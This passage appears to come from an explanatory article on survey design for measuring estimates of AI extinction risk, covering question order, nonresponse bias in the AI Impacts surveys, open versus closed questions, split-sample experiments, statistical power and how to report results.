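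In their best-known example, from 1979, they asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it came after a question about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% did. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was almost the same in either order, at 83% or 84%.

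In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 14 samples in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. Support for the woman who wants no more children again fell significantly in 12 of the samples, including both German ones, where it fell by about 21 percentage points. It did not fall significantly in Japan. The effect was no weaker among educated people, so AI researchers may be susceptible to it despite their doctorates.

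Nobody is sure why this happens. As with the questions about marriage and life satisfaction, respondents may take the second question to exclude what the first one covered. But when another team asked people to explain their answers, none of them mentioned birth defects. Another possible explanation is that the woman's reason looks weak beside a more compelling one, but that doesn't explain the ten-point drop in Denmark, where people found both reasons about equally good.

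Earlier questions could raise or lower answers to a question about extinction. After a question about terrorists using AI, some respondents may leave terrorism out of their answer because they have already dealt with it. After a question about fake news, which many consider almost certain, extinction may seem remote by comparison. Both effects would lower the answer, while a list of AI disasters could raise it by bringing causes of extinction to mind.

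The abortion experiment suggests asking the broad question before the specific one. Answers to the broad question changed when it came second, while answers to the specific question barely depended on the order, so asking the broad question first leaves both nearly unaffected. AI Impacts uses the opposite order, asking about specific jobs before full automation.

### Thomas Dietterich's objection

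Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to questions that told respondents to assume someone will eventually build human-level AI, because almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His criticism applies to the question with five categories for AI's long-run effect, but not to the three wordings of the extinction question, which don't make that assumption.

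His words and his refusal raise separate problems, and a survey could have either one without the other. The questions may prime the people who answer them, and may drive away people who disagree with the perspective they reflect.

AI Impacts replies to such critics with several facts. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The response rate was 15%, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The first three facts are evidence about who took part, not about priming, since a primed respondent can finish a survey as easily as anyone else.

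### Did the survey drive sceptics away?

The numbers that Grace and colleagues give for each stage show where AI Impacts lost people.

| Stage, October 2023 | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 14.4% |

The 95% completion rate covers only people who started the survey. It is good evidence that few of them left in protest, and a clear improvement on 2022, when 73% finished. But it doesn't show that those who finished approved of the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

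The completion rate also leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if they all left because of that mention, the effect would be limited. The mean answer for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9% among the 2,704 people who gave one, and it would have been about 7.4% if everyone else who opened the survey had answered 0%.

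Of the people who didn't finish, 96% never opened the survey at all. The 15% response rate can't show whether they would have answered differently. It is respectable for a survey of this size, since an analysis of 199 surveys that AI Impacts cites suggests about 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. If r is the response rate, then

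survey mean − true mean = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean).

For the general extinction wording, the respondents' mean was 16.2%. If the 85% of invitees who did not respond would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be 6.7%, so the survey's figure would be 9.5 points too high. If they would also have averaged 16.2%, nonresponse would not have biased the mean.

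The vague invitation is the best reason to think that the gap is small, because people can't easily avoid a topic they don't know about. But the topic wasn't completely hidden, since the emails named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. Dietterich said the questions were the same kind "as in previous years", so he already knew what to expect. One reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers might not have bothered to open the survey. Its neutral topic makes this less likely, but people who find speculation about the future pointless may also ignore a survey about "the future of AI progress".

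In 2022, AI Impacts tried survey invitations with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. This wasn't a careful experiment, and even with equal response rates, different logos could attract people with different opinions.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. The citation result fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, that junior people would be more likely to reply. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers' requests for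 more work. Most of these characteristics had no significant link with people's answers, but the comparison can't detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents who are otherwise similar.

In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 replied, and two gave reasons connected with their views. One was concerned about advocacy for slowing AI, and the other about long-term risks taking attention from "systemic problems". AI Impacts considers it unlikely that at least 10% of non-respondents refused for such reasons. Even if 10% did, and all of them would have answered 0%, the mean would fall only from 16.2% to 14.8%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The median was also the same among people who had thought little about the subject, which also suggests that non-response had little effect on the results.

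All this makes it unlikely that people like Dietterich account for much of the published figure. A stronger test would vary how much people are paid to respond. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%, and the group offered payment responded at a much higher rate. It then offered payment to everyone. AI Impacts suggests paying some people far more than $50 in a future round. If the extra respondents gave lower estimates, people who still didn't respond might do so too.

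### Did the earlier questions prime the respondents?

Only the last of AI Impacts' figures concerns question order. Half of the respondents began with everyday harms rather than extinction, but a list of harms can still make respondents think about danger. Everyone was also supposed to get the five-category question, which gives "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad outcome, before the main extinction question at the end, so no respondent was meant to first encounter the idea there.

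AI Impacts randomly chose half the respondents to see the everyday harms first, so comparing the two halves' extinction estimates could help measure the effect. A difference would show that the early questions matter. Similar estimates would be only partly reassuring, because both halves saw the five-category question. Dietterich's concern about priming is plausible but will remain untested until someone publishes such a comparison.

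He also argued that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Reordering the questions can't prevent that. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers are concerned about the risk. This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the question is harmless. Asking about several possible causes of extinction in random order would avoid singling out AI, though respondents would then judge AI's risk against that of nuclear war and asteroids.

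### Open and closed questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, it estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When the polling firm YouGov gave people in Britain a list of causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% chose AI.

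The table compares these results with those from other ways of asking the public. The 53% comes from a Yahoo News poll by YouGov, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Question | Country and date | Share giving AI or calling it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Name three likely causes of extinction | US, before the 2024 British survey | 7% |
| Name three likely causes of extinction | Netherlands, before the 2024 British survey | 11% |
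| Name three likely causes of extinction | Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% |
| How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | US, October 2025 | 53% ("somewhat" or "very" likely) |

The surveys cover different countries and years, so question format can't explain all of these differences. The two British surveys are the closest comparison. Most people in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. That alone should have made YouGov's percentages lower. Its figure for climate change was lower, at 38% compared with 58% in the open survey, but its figure for AI was higher.

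Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. Some people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Others may think of it but worry that writing "killer robots" would look silly, and seeing it on a list makes it a respectable answer. The list lets this second group report what they already believed, so an open question isn't always a more accurate measure of people's beliefs.

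The 9% figure also doesn't measure how many people think AI could cause extinction, since a respondent could believe that AI is quite dangerous and still put climate change, nuclear war and pandemics ahead of it. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1%.

### The 3% of AI researchers who named existential risk

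In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question of this kind, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first reported the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,718 answers. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

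The London survey team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting every survey that someone started. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people in the final analysis. Completed surveys made up 5.3% of all addresses emailed, compared with about 13% for the AI Impacts survey in 2023. The London survey is therefore more exposed to non-response bias, but we can't tell from the rate whether worried or unworried people were more likely to reply.

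The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team used 51 categories and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could count in up to three categories. Some of these respondents may not have had a catastrophe in mind. Merging categories also doesn't make existential risk the leading worry, because someone could merge malicious use with misuse too. But the researchers' choice of categories can affect the result of an open question too, after respondents have answered.

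O'Donovan and colleagues present their finding as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. They criticise AI Impacts for treating respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and the diversity of their views. They have a point, because respondents who must give a number can't say that the question is misguided. But AI Impacts also publishes how widely its respondents disagree, and an open question that allows only one worry leaves out any others a respondent has.

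In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers that the survey "suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because the survey asked what worried people most, and people can be concerned about a risk that isn't their greatest worry. In the same survey, 77% of researchers selected misinformation from a list of possible harms (Tech Brew, 2025), but only 8.8% named it as their greatest worry.

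Naming a worry requires people to rank their concerns, while giving a probability requires them to judge one event by itself. Suppose that 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 90% chance that AI will damage elections. If they all name misinformation, 0% name extinction, yet their median probability of extinction is 5%. If instead three researchers see a 50% chance of extinction and name it, while the other 97 see no chance, then 3% name extinction but the median probability is zero. Neither the share who name a risk nor the median probability therefore determines the other.

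The MIT panel judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and its members also named their top three concerns. IDM reports that only 26.8% of members chose the most popular concern, weapons and cyberattacks. Because each member could choose only three of the 24 risks, an even spread would give each risk 12.5%, however likely the experts thought they all were.

The London survey is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' chief worry, and the AI Impacts survey is good evidence that more than a few of them nonetheless take it seriously.

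### An order that limits these effects

The designer can start with questions that suggest nothing about risk, such as respondents' field and years of experience. After these, a suitable order is:

1. an open question about the effects respondents expect AI to have, good or bad
2. the general extinction question
3. questions about particular causes, such as loss of control or deliberate misuse
4. questions about everyday harms and benefits

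The open question has to come first because respondents can't answer spontaneously once they have read a list. The software should also stop them from going back to change their answer. Asking "What most worries you?" assumes that respondents are worried, so it is more neutral to ask what effects they expect. Open answers take time to write and sort, and Rethink Priorities left its open question out of a larger survey for that reason. Putting the question to only a few hundred randomly chosen respondents would take less time.

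If the general extinction question comes second, no list of causes or harms can influence the answers to it. But sceptics then see it early, when they have put little effort into the survey and can easily leave. AI Impacts puts extinction at the end, which lowers the risk of people leaving but raises the risk of priming. If many people leave at the extinction question in a pilot, the designer may have to move it later in the survey. If the survey is mainly about everyday harms, those should come before extinction, since they may look trivial after it.

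Within the third and fourth blocks, each respondent should see the questions in a random order. Each answer may still depend on the one before it, but the order will not consistently favor any one cause or harm.

The invitation should describe the subject broadly and truthfully. "The future of AI" is fair for a survey that covers all of these topics, but misleading for one that asks only about extinction. The invitation should also name the sponsor without describing its mission, as in "Researchers at this university are running the survey, and this foundation is paying for it." A sponsor's name can still put some people off, but hiding it would give critics a better reason to distrust the results. The survey's last page can explain the sponsor's aims in full and let respondents withdraw their answers. The number who withdraw would give some idea of how many, like van Erven, regret taking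 part.

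## Testing versions against each other and reporting the results

A survey designer can follow all the advice on wording, format and order and still write a question that confuses people. She may not notice, because she knows what she meant. She needs to watch other people answer the question, then give different versions to random groups and compare the results.

### Think-aloud interviews

In a think-aloud interview, someone takes the survey while telling an interviewer what she is thinking. Suppose the vision researcher reads AI Impacts' general extinction wording, which has no deadline. She says that it presumably means this century, that she is thinking of a film about robots, and that 1% would sound dismissive, so she'll put 5%. The interviewer learns that she supplied her own deadline and chose the number partly for its tone, neither of which he could have learned from the 5% alone.

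An interviewer testing a question shouldn't explain it, since nobody will explain it to respondents in the real survey. After the respondent answers, the interviewer can ask what she took "disempowerment" to mean and what would have led her to give a different probability, such as 10%.

A few interviews will find common misunderstandings but may miss rarer ones. If a share q of the population misreads a question, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people does so is

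1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

With 12 think-aloud interviews, the chance of seeing a mistake at least once is 93% if one person in five makes it, but only 46% if one in twenty does. People probably also read more carefully when thinking aloud than they would alone, so some mistakes will appear only in the real survey.

Grace and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and students to test the new questions for their October 2023 survey. AI Impacts lists this testing among the survey's strengths, but its FAQ doesn't give the number of interviews or the resulting changes to the questions. Publishing a list of any misunderstandings the interviews revealed would help others write similar questions.

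Most of the survey's questions came from the 2016 round, and AI Impacts has kept them almost unchanged so that it can compare years. For consistency, the researchers have also kept a mistake from an earlier survey. The question about human-level AI asks for probabilities within 10, 20 and 40 years, while the other timing questions use 10, 20 and 50.

Some people gave faulty answers in the 2023 survey even though it had been tested. About 200 people, or 7% of those who answered the timing questions, at least once gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. This is impossible, because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Some people gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing 100% among the dates. Others typed a year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed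 the impossible answers and converted the years to numbers of years. A designer can also use such errors to decide which questions to test again before the next round.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

A split-sample experiment is the main test of how much a wording changes a whole population's answers, which interviews can't show. It randomly assigns each respondent one version of the question, so the groups should be alike in everything else, including how worried they were about AI beforehand.

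Two random groups will differ slightly even if they answer the same question. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. If a share p<sub>1</sub> of n<sub>1</sub> people in one group and a share p<sub>2</sub> of n<sub>2</sub> people in the other give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub> ).

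In October 2023, 47% of the 1,321 people who got the general wording answered 10% or more, as did 51% of the 661 who got the control wording. The standard error of the difference is √(0.47 × 0.53/1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49/661), or about 2.4 percentage points. The difference of 4 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a difference statistically significant. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only about one time in twenty.

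The table gives the same calculation for all three pairs of wordings. The last column repeats it for the means, using a guessed standard deviation of 25 points for individual answers.

| Wordings compared | Difference in share giving 10% or more | In standard errors | Difference in means | In standard errors (assumed spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control minus general | 4 points | 1.7 | 3.2 points | 2.7 |
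| General minus 100-year | 6 points | 2.5 | 1.8 points | 1.5 |
| Control minus 100-year | 10 points | 3.7 | 5.0 points | 3.6 |

The shares suggest that adding a deadline made a difference and that naming loss of control may not have, while the means suggest the opposite. A researcher who looked at both could report whichever supported her theory. She can avoid this by publishing her planned analysis before she collects the data, as Grace and colleagues did for their survey as a whole.

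The 1.7 is also imprecise because the published shares are rounded to whole numbers. The unrounded difference between the general and control wordings could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points, or 1.3 to 2.1 standard errors. Readers can calculate the exact figure from the anonymised answers, which are public.

The difference is also illogical, because the control wording describes a subset of what the general wording covers and so shouldn't get higher answers. If the true shares were equal, a difference of 4 points or more in this direction would occur about one time in twenty. This is decent evidence that naming the cause raised the answers, but a designer should want to see it replicated before relying on it.

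### How many people each version needs

A small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The power of an experiment is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. For 80% power, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [ p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

people. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it four times in five. To tell 40% from 50%, the formula gives 384 people in each group. To tell 42.5% from 47.5%, it gives 1,548. So when shares are near 45%, a designer needs about 400 people per group to detect a 10-point difference and about 1,600 to detect a 5-point one. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

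With AI Impacts' 2023 group sizes, the comparison between the general and control wordings needed a difference of nearly 7 points to reach 80% power. If the true difference was 4 points, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The December 2024 survey got 1,489 answers to the extinction question. If it divided respondents among the wordings in the same way, it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

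Careless answers increase the number of respondents needed to detect a difference between versions. *How to Run Surveys* (Stantcheva, 2022) includes attention and carelessness among the problems survey designers have to deal with. If a fifth of respondents type a number without reading the question, a true 5-point difference shrinks to 4 points, and each group needs about 2,500 people instead of 1,600.

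Few surveys of experts have that many respondents. The LEAP panel has 339 experts, so a comparison between two halves of the panel would have 80% power only for differences of about 15 points or more in such a share. But the same people answer every few weeks, so researchers can repeat a test on many questions and see whether the versions differ in the same direction each time.

By November 2025, Murphy and colleagues had tested two features of the LEAP panel's surveys: the default values that respondents see in the interactive answer boxes, which are a likely source of anchoring, and the order of the options within a question. They promised the results in a later report and planned further experiments on wording and question order. The results are worth looking for because most of the evidence on anchoring and answer order comes from people with no special knowledge of the subject.

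### One question, from draft to experiment

Suppose a university wants to survey 1,600 engineers about extinction. Someone writes this draft:

> Leading scientists have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. How likely do you think this is? ____%

In the first interviews, one engineer answers 10% because leading scientists wouldn't bother to warn people about a 1% risk. Another asks whether "wipe out" means everyone or nearly everyone, and a third says that it will surely happen in the next million years. The designer removes the opening sentence, defines the outcome and adds a date:

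> What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? ____%

In the next interviews, an engineer wonders whether to include terrorists who use AI to design a virus. Another includes any future nuclear war, because armies will use AI to schedule their fuel deliveries. A third types 0.05 and says aloud that she means 5%. The designer writes a final version:

> "Human extinction" means that no humans are left alive. It counts as caused by AI if AI systems played a major part, whether they acted on their own or people used them to cause it.
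>
> What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100? ____%
>
> You can use decimals. If you think there is no chance at all, enter 0.

On the next screen, the third engineer reads that 0.05% is the same as 1 in 2,000 and is asked whether that is what she meant. Readers could still disagree about what "a major part" means, but a longer definition might confuse more of them than it helps. The question also leaves out disempowerment, so its answers aren't directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts survey.

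The university also wants to know whether a briefing or the response format would change the answers. It can test both at once by randomly dividing the engineers into four groups of 400:

| | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | Group A | Group B |
| Briefing | Group C | Group D |

All four groups see the definition. Groups C and D also read 150 words by someone who is worried about extinction and 150 words by someone who is not, in random order. Groups A and B instead read 300 words about the history of bridge building, so that dropout rates stay similar across groups. Groups B and D complete the sentence "The chance is 1 in ____", with a box to tick for "no chance at all". No group sees reference events, because adding them would change another part of the survey at the same time.

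Comparing A with B shows the effect of the format on engineers who haven't read the briefing, and comparing C with D shows it for those who have. Comparing A with C shows the effect of the briefing on answers given as percentages, and comparing B with D shows its effect on answers given as odds. Group A's answers can also serve as the university's estimate of current opinion. For all comparisons, the university should use the answers people gave before the confirmation screen, because that screen shows everyone the other format.

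The designer converts every answer to a probability and counts how many are above 3%. Few people type exactly 3%, so it hardly matters whether she counts answers "above" or "at or above" that figure. With a threshold of 5% or 10%, it could matter a great deal. Suppose these are the results:

| Share answering above 3% | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 58% | 30% |
| Briefing | 60% | 45% |

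The university would have concluded that the briefing did almost nothing if it had used only percentages, but would have found a rise of 15 points if it had used only odds. Asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the share by 28 points without a briefing and by 15 points with one. Perhaps engineers who had just considered the arguments held firmer opinions, which depended less on the answer format.

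The designer shouldn't be too confident about that, because the claim rests on the difference between two differences, which is much harder to measure than a single difference. With 400 people in each group and shares near 45%, the experiment has 80% power to detect a difference of about 10 points between any two groups. A change in the format's effect would have to be at least about 14 points to be detected with the same power, and the change here is 13 points.

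### A difference doesn't show which version is better

If group A and group B give different answers, the engineers are sensitive to the format. The experiment can't show which format brought their answers closer to the truth or to what they already believed. Both sets of answers could be far off, so averaging them wouldn't necessarily help. Researchers can use several partial checks to choose between versions.

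One way to compare versions is to count logical contradictions in the answers. A respondent's probability of extinction from AI should not exceed her probability of extinction from any cause, and her probability of extinction by 2100 should be at least as high as by 2050. If people contradict themselves twice as often in one format, they probably understand it less well. Researchers who delete contradictory answers should therefore first count them separately for each version.

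Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public, the median answer differed by a factor of more than half a million depending on whether people answered in percentages or odds. Yet in both formats, the median for extinction from AI was lower than the median for extinction from any cause, as it should be. Someone who answers 0% to every question is also consistent.

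Researchers can also ask the same people the same question again after a few weeks. If nothing important has happened in between, most of the change in their answers is noise, and versions with less noise are easier to answer reliably. If the random errors in the two answers are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the changes is √2 times that of the error in a single answer. For example, a standard deviation of 14 points in the changes implies one of about 10 points in each answer's error.

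The interval between asking a question and asking it again affects what the comparison can show. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time asked the LEAP panel to update its answers to a question from the panel's first survey, in summer 2025. Such updates are a good way to learn how opinions respond to events, but AI changed so much in those months that they can't show how reliable the question is.

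People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, or because they make the same mistake twice. Someone who writes 50% to mean "no idea" in March will probably do so again in April. A stable median is also weak evidence that individuals gave stable answers. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this could have happened even if everyone who took part twice had changed their answer.

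Accuracy on questions with known answers seems to be a more direct test. Researchers could randomly assign groups to different formats, ask them to forecast events due within a year, and score the results. However, it is difficult to find questions similar enough to extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using groups of early warning signs that experts expect to be closely linked to the long-run outcome but only weakly linked to each other. Choosing these signs requires a judgement about how the disaster would happen, and people who disagree about extinction will often disagree about that too.

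Existing evidence gives little reason to hope that short-term accuracy will settle long-term disagreements. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis of the Persuasion Tournament that found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs. They also divided 832 members of the American public into two equal groups, one more accurate and one less accurate, based on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, and compared the groups on 68 forecasts about AI. The groups were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of these forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more progress on 22%.

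Small probabilities also take a very long time to check. If one format leads people to say 1% and another 0.1%, about ten of 1,000 independent events of this kind should happen if the first figure is right, and about one if the second is. With 20 events, probably none would happen either way. Karger and colleagues propose exercises in simulated worlds to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%. Survey designers could use similar simulations to compare formats, because they would know the true chance of each event. They would learn which format helps people express a small probability they have worked out, which is a different problem from having no idea what the probability is.

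### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues propose randomly dividing highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median. If one team's median for extinction from AI is 0.4%, members of the other team who predicted 0.5% score better than those who predicted 5%. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even though the question is about 2100.

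This resembles a contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined, in which newspaper readers win a prize by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Keynes's readers gain nothing by choosing the faces they find prettiest, whereas Karger and colleagues want rules that reward honest effort. If a forecaster knows that the other team is skilled and is studying the question carefully, and she can't communicate with it, her best guess about its answer should be close to her best guess about the truth.

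This argument fails if forecasters can succeed more easily by colluding or by all settling on an obvious number. Karger and colleagues discuss both problems and say the rules have to make these strategies impractical or unattractive. This would be difficult for extinction because an obvious number already exists. AI Impacts' 5% has appeared in many news reports, and a forecaster who knows nothing about AI could reasonably expect others to stay near it.

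Reciprocal scoring also can't show which version of a question is better if the version affects both teams in the same way. Suppose two teams answer in percentages, each with a median of 5% and a prediction of 5% for the other. Two other teams answer in odds, each with a median of 1 in a million and a matching prediction for the other. All four teams get perfect scores, but they earned them by anticipating the effect of the format.

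Karger and colleagues would trust what they call a "silver-standard" measure only where it demonstrably reduces random variation or systematic bias, or predicts things that researchers can check. They report that scores for predicting other people's forecasts are highly correlated with scores for predicting events, at least in the short run. They also propose "shadowing", in which forecasters answer every long-range question twice, once to predict the event and once to predict the other team's median. Over time, this could show where the two kinds of accuracy diverge, but for extinction, researchers will only ever be able to score predictions of the other team's median.

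The method suits a tournament of skilled forecasters who would otherwise have no incentive to work hard on distant questions. It is a poor fit for a survey of current opinion, in which respondents should report their own views. But it could still help there, because questions about other people's answers can make it easier to be truthful about embarrassing opinions, as a reader points out in a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A survey could ask respondents for their own probability and then for their colleagues' median. If they consistently expected their colleagues to be more worried than they themselves claimed to be, some might be playing down their own answers.

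These checks are better at eliminating bad versions of a question, and none of them would by itself justify replacing a percentage question with an odds question, or the reverse. If people often misread one version in interviews or contradict themselves when answering it, the designer should drop it. If two versions pass every check but still produce different answers, she should publish both results.

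### Reporting the results

A report needs to give the exact text of each question, including instructions, definitions and any answer the software filled in by default. It should also give the survey dates and the text just before each question. A paraphrase can change the meaning even when the researchers write it themselves. The LEAP report, for example, first presented predicted shares of votes as probabilities.

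Researchers should report the results for each version before any average of them. Grace and colleagues do this well for extinction. They say in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so even people who read no further learn that the answers varied with the question. For human-level AI, they put the combined date of 2047 in the abstract and discuss the difference between the two date formats later. A journalist who read only the abstract would not know that one format produced a date twice as far away as the other.

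Reports should give both the median and the mean, because a reader who sees only one could think that researchers are much calmer or much more alarmed than they are. In October 2023, the median for the general extinction wording was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce the same figures. If the 60% answer changed to 20%, the mean would fall to 8.2%, but the median would stay at 5% because it is the middle answer.

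Even together, the median and mean don't show how opinion is divided. Many different sets of answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the report should include the full distribution. A graph with ordinary percentage steps puts all answers below 1% in a single bar. A table can separate 0%, answers between 0% and 0.1%, answers from 0.1% to 1%, and so on. It can also show exactly 50% on its own line, because some people use it to mean they don't know. For many of their forecasts, Murphy and colleagues publish the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, which take up little space and show how far the experts disagree.

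Journalists can mistakenly turn "a median probability of 5%" into "5% of experts", but the two mean different things. If 5% of experts were certain that AI would cause extinction and the rest gave it no chance, the median would be zero. The median would be 5% if every expert gave extinction a 5% chance, even though none of them would expect it to happen. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general wording gave a probability of at least 10%, so "5% of experts" would make the concern sound much rarer than it was. Researchers can make this mistake less likely by avoiding the word "median" in a press release and writing "at least half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or higher".

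Readers also need to know whose answers the researchers left out or adjusted. Grace and colleagues list their exclusions for each question. They dropped only two answers to the extinction questions, both because they fell outside the range 0–100%. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who answered the first LEAP survey had ties to effective altruism, a movement with close links to AI safety work, compared with 14% of those invited. They gave these experts less weight and showed that doing so changed the results very little. Without that comparison, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that these experts had determined the results.

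For the imaginary engineers, a short public summary might read:

> In March 2027 we asked 1,600 engineers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100. Among those who read no arguments beforehand, 58% gave an answer above 3% when we asked for a percentage, and 30% did when we asked for odds. Among those who first read arguments on both sides, the figures were 60% and 45%. We do not know which format gives more accurate answers.

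An editor might cut this to "58% of engineers see a real risk of extinction from AI". The university can make that harder by putting both the 58% and the 30% in the headline of its press release.
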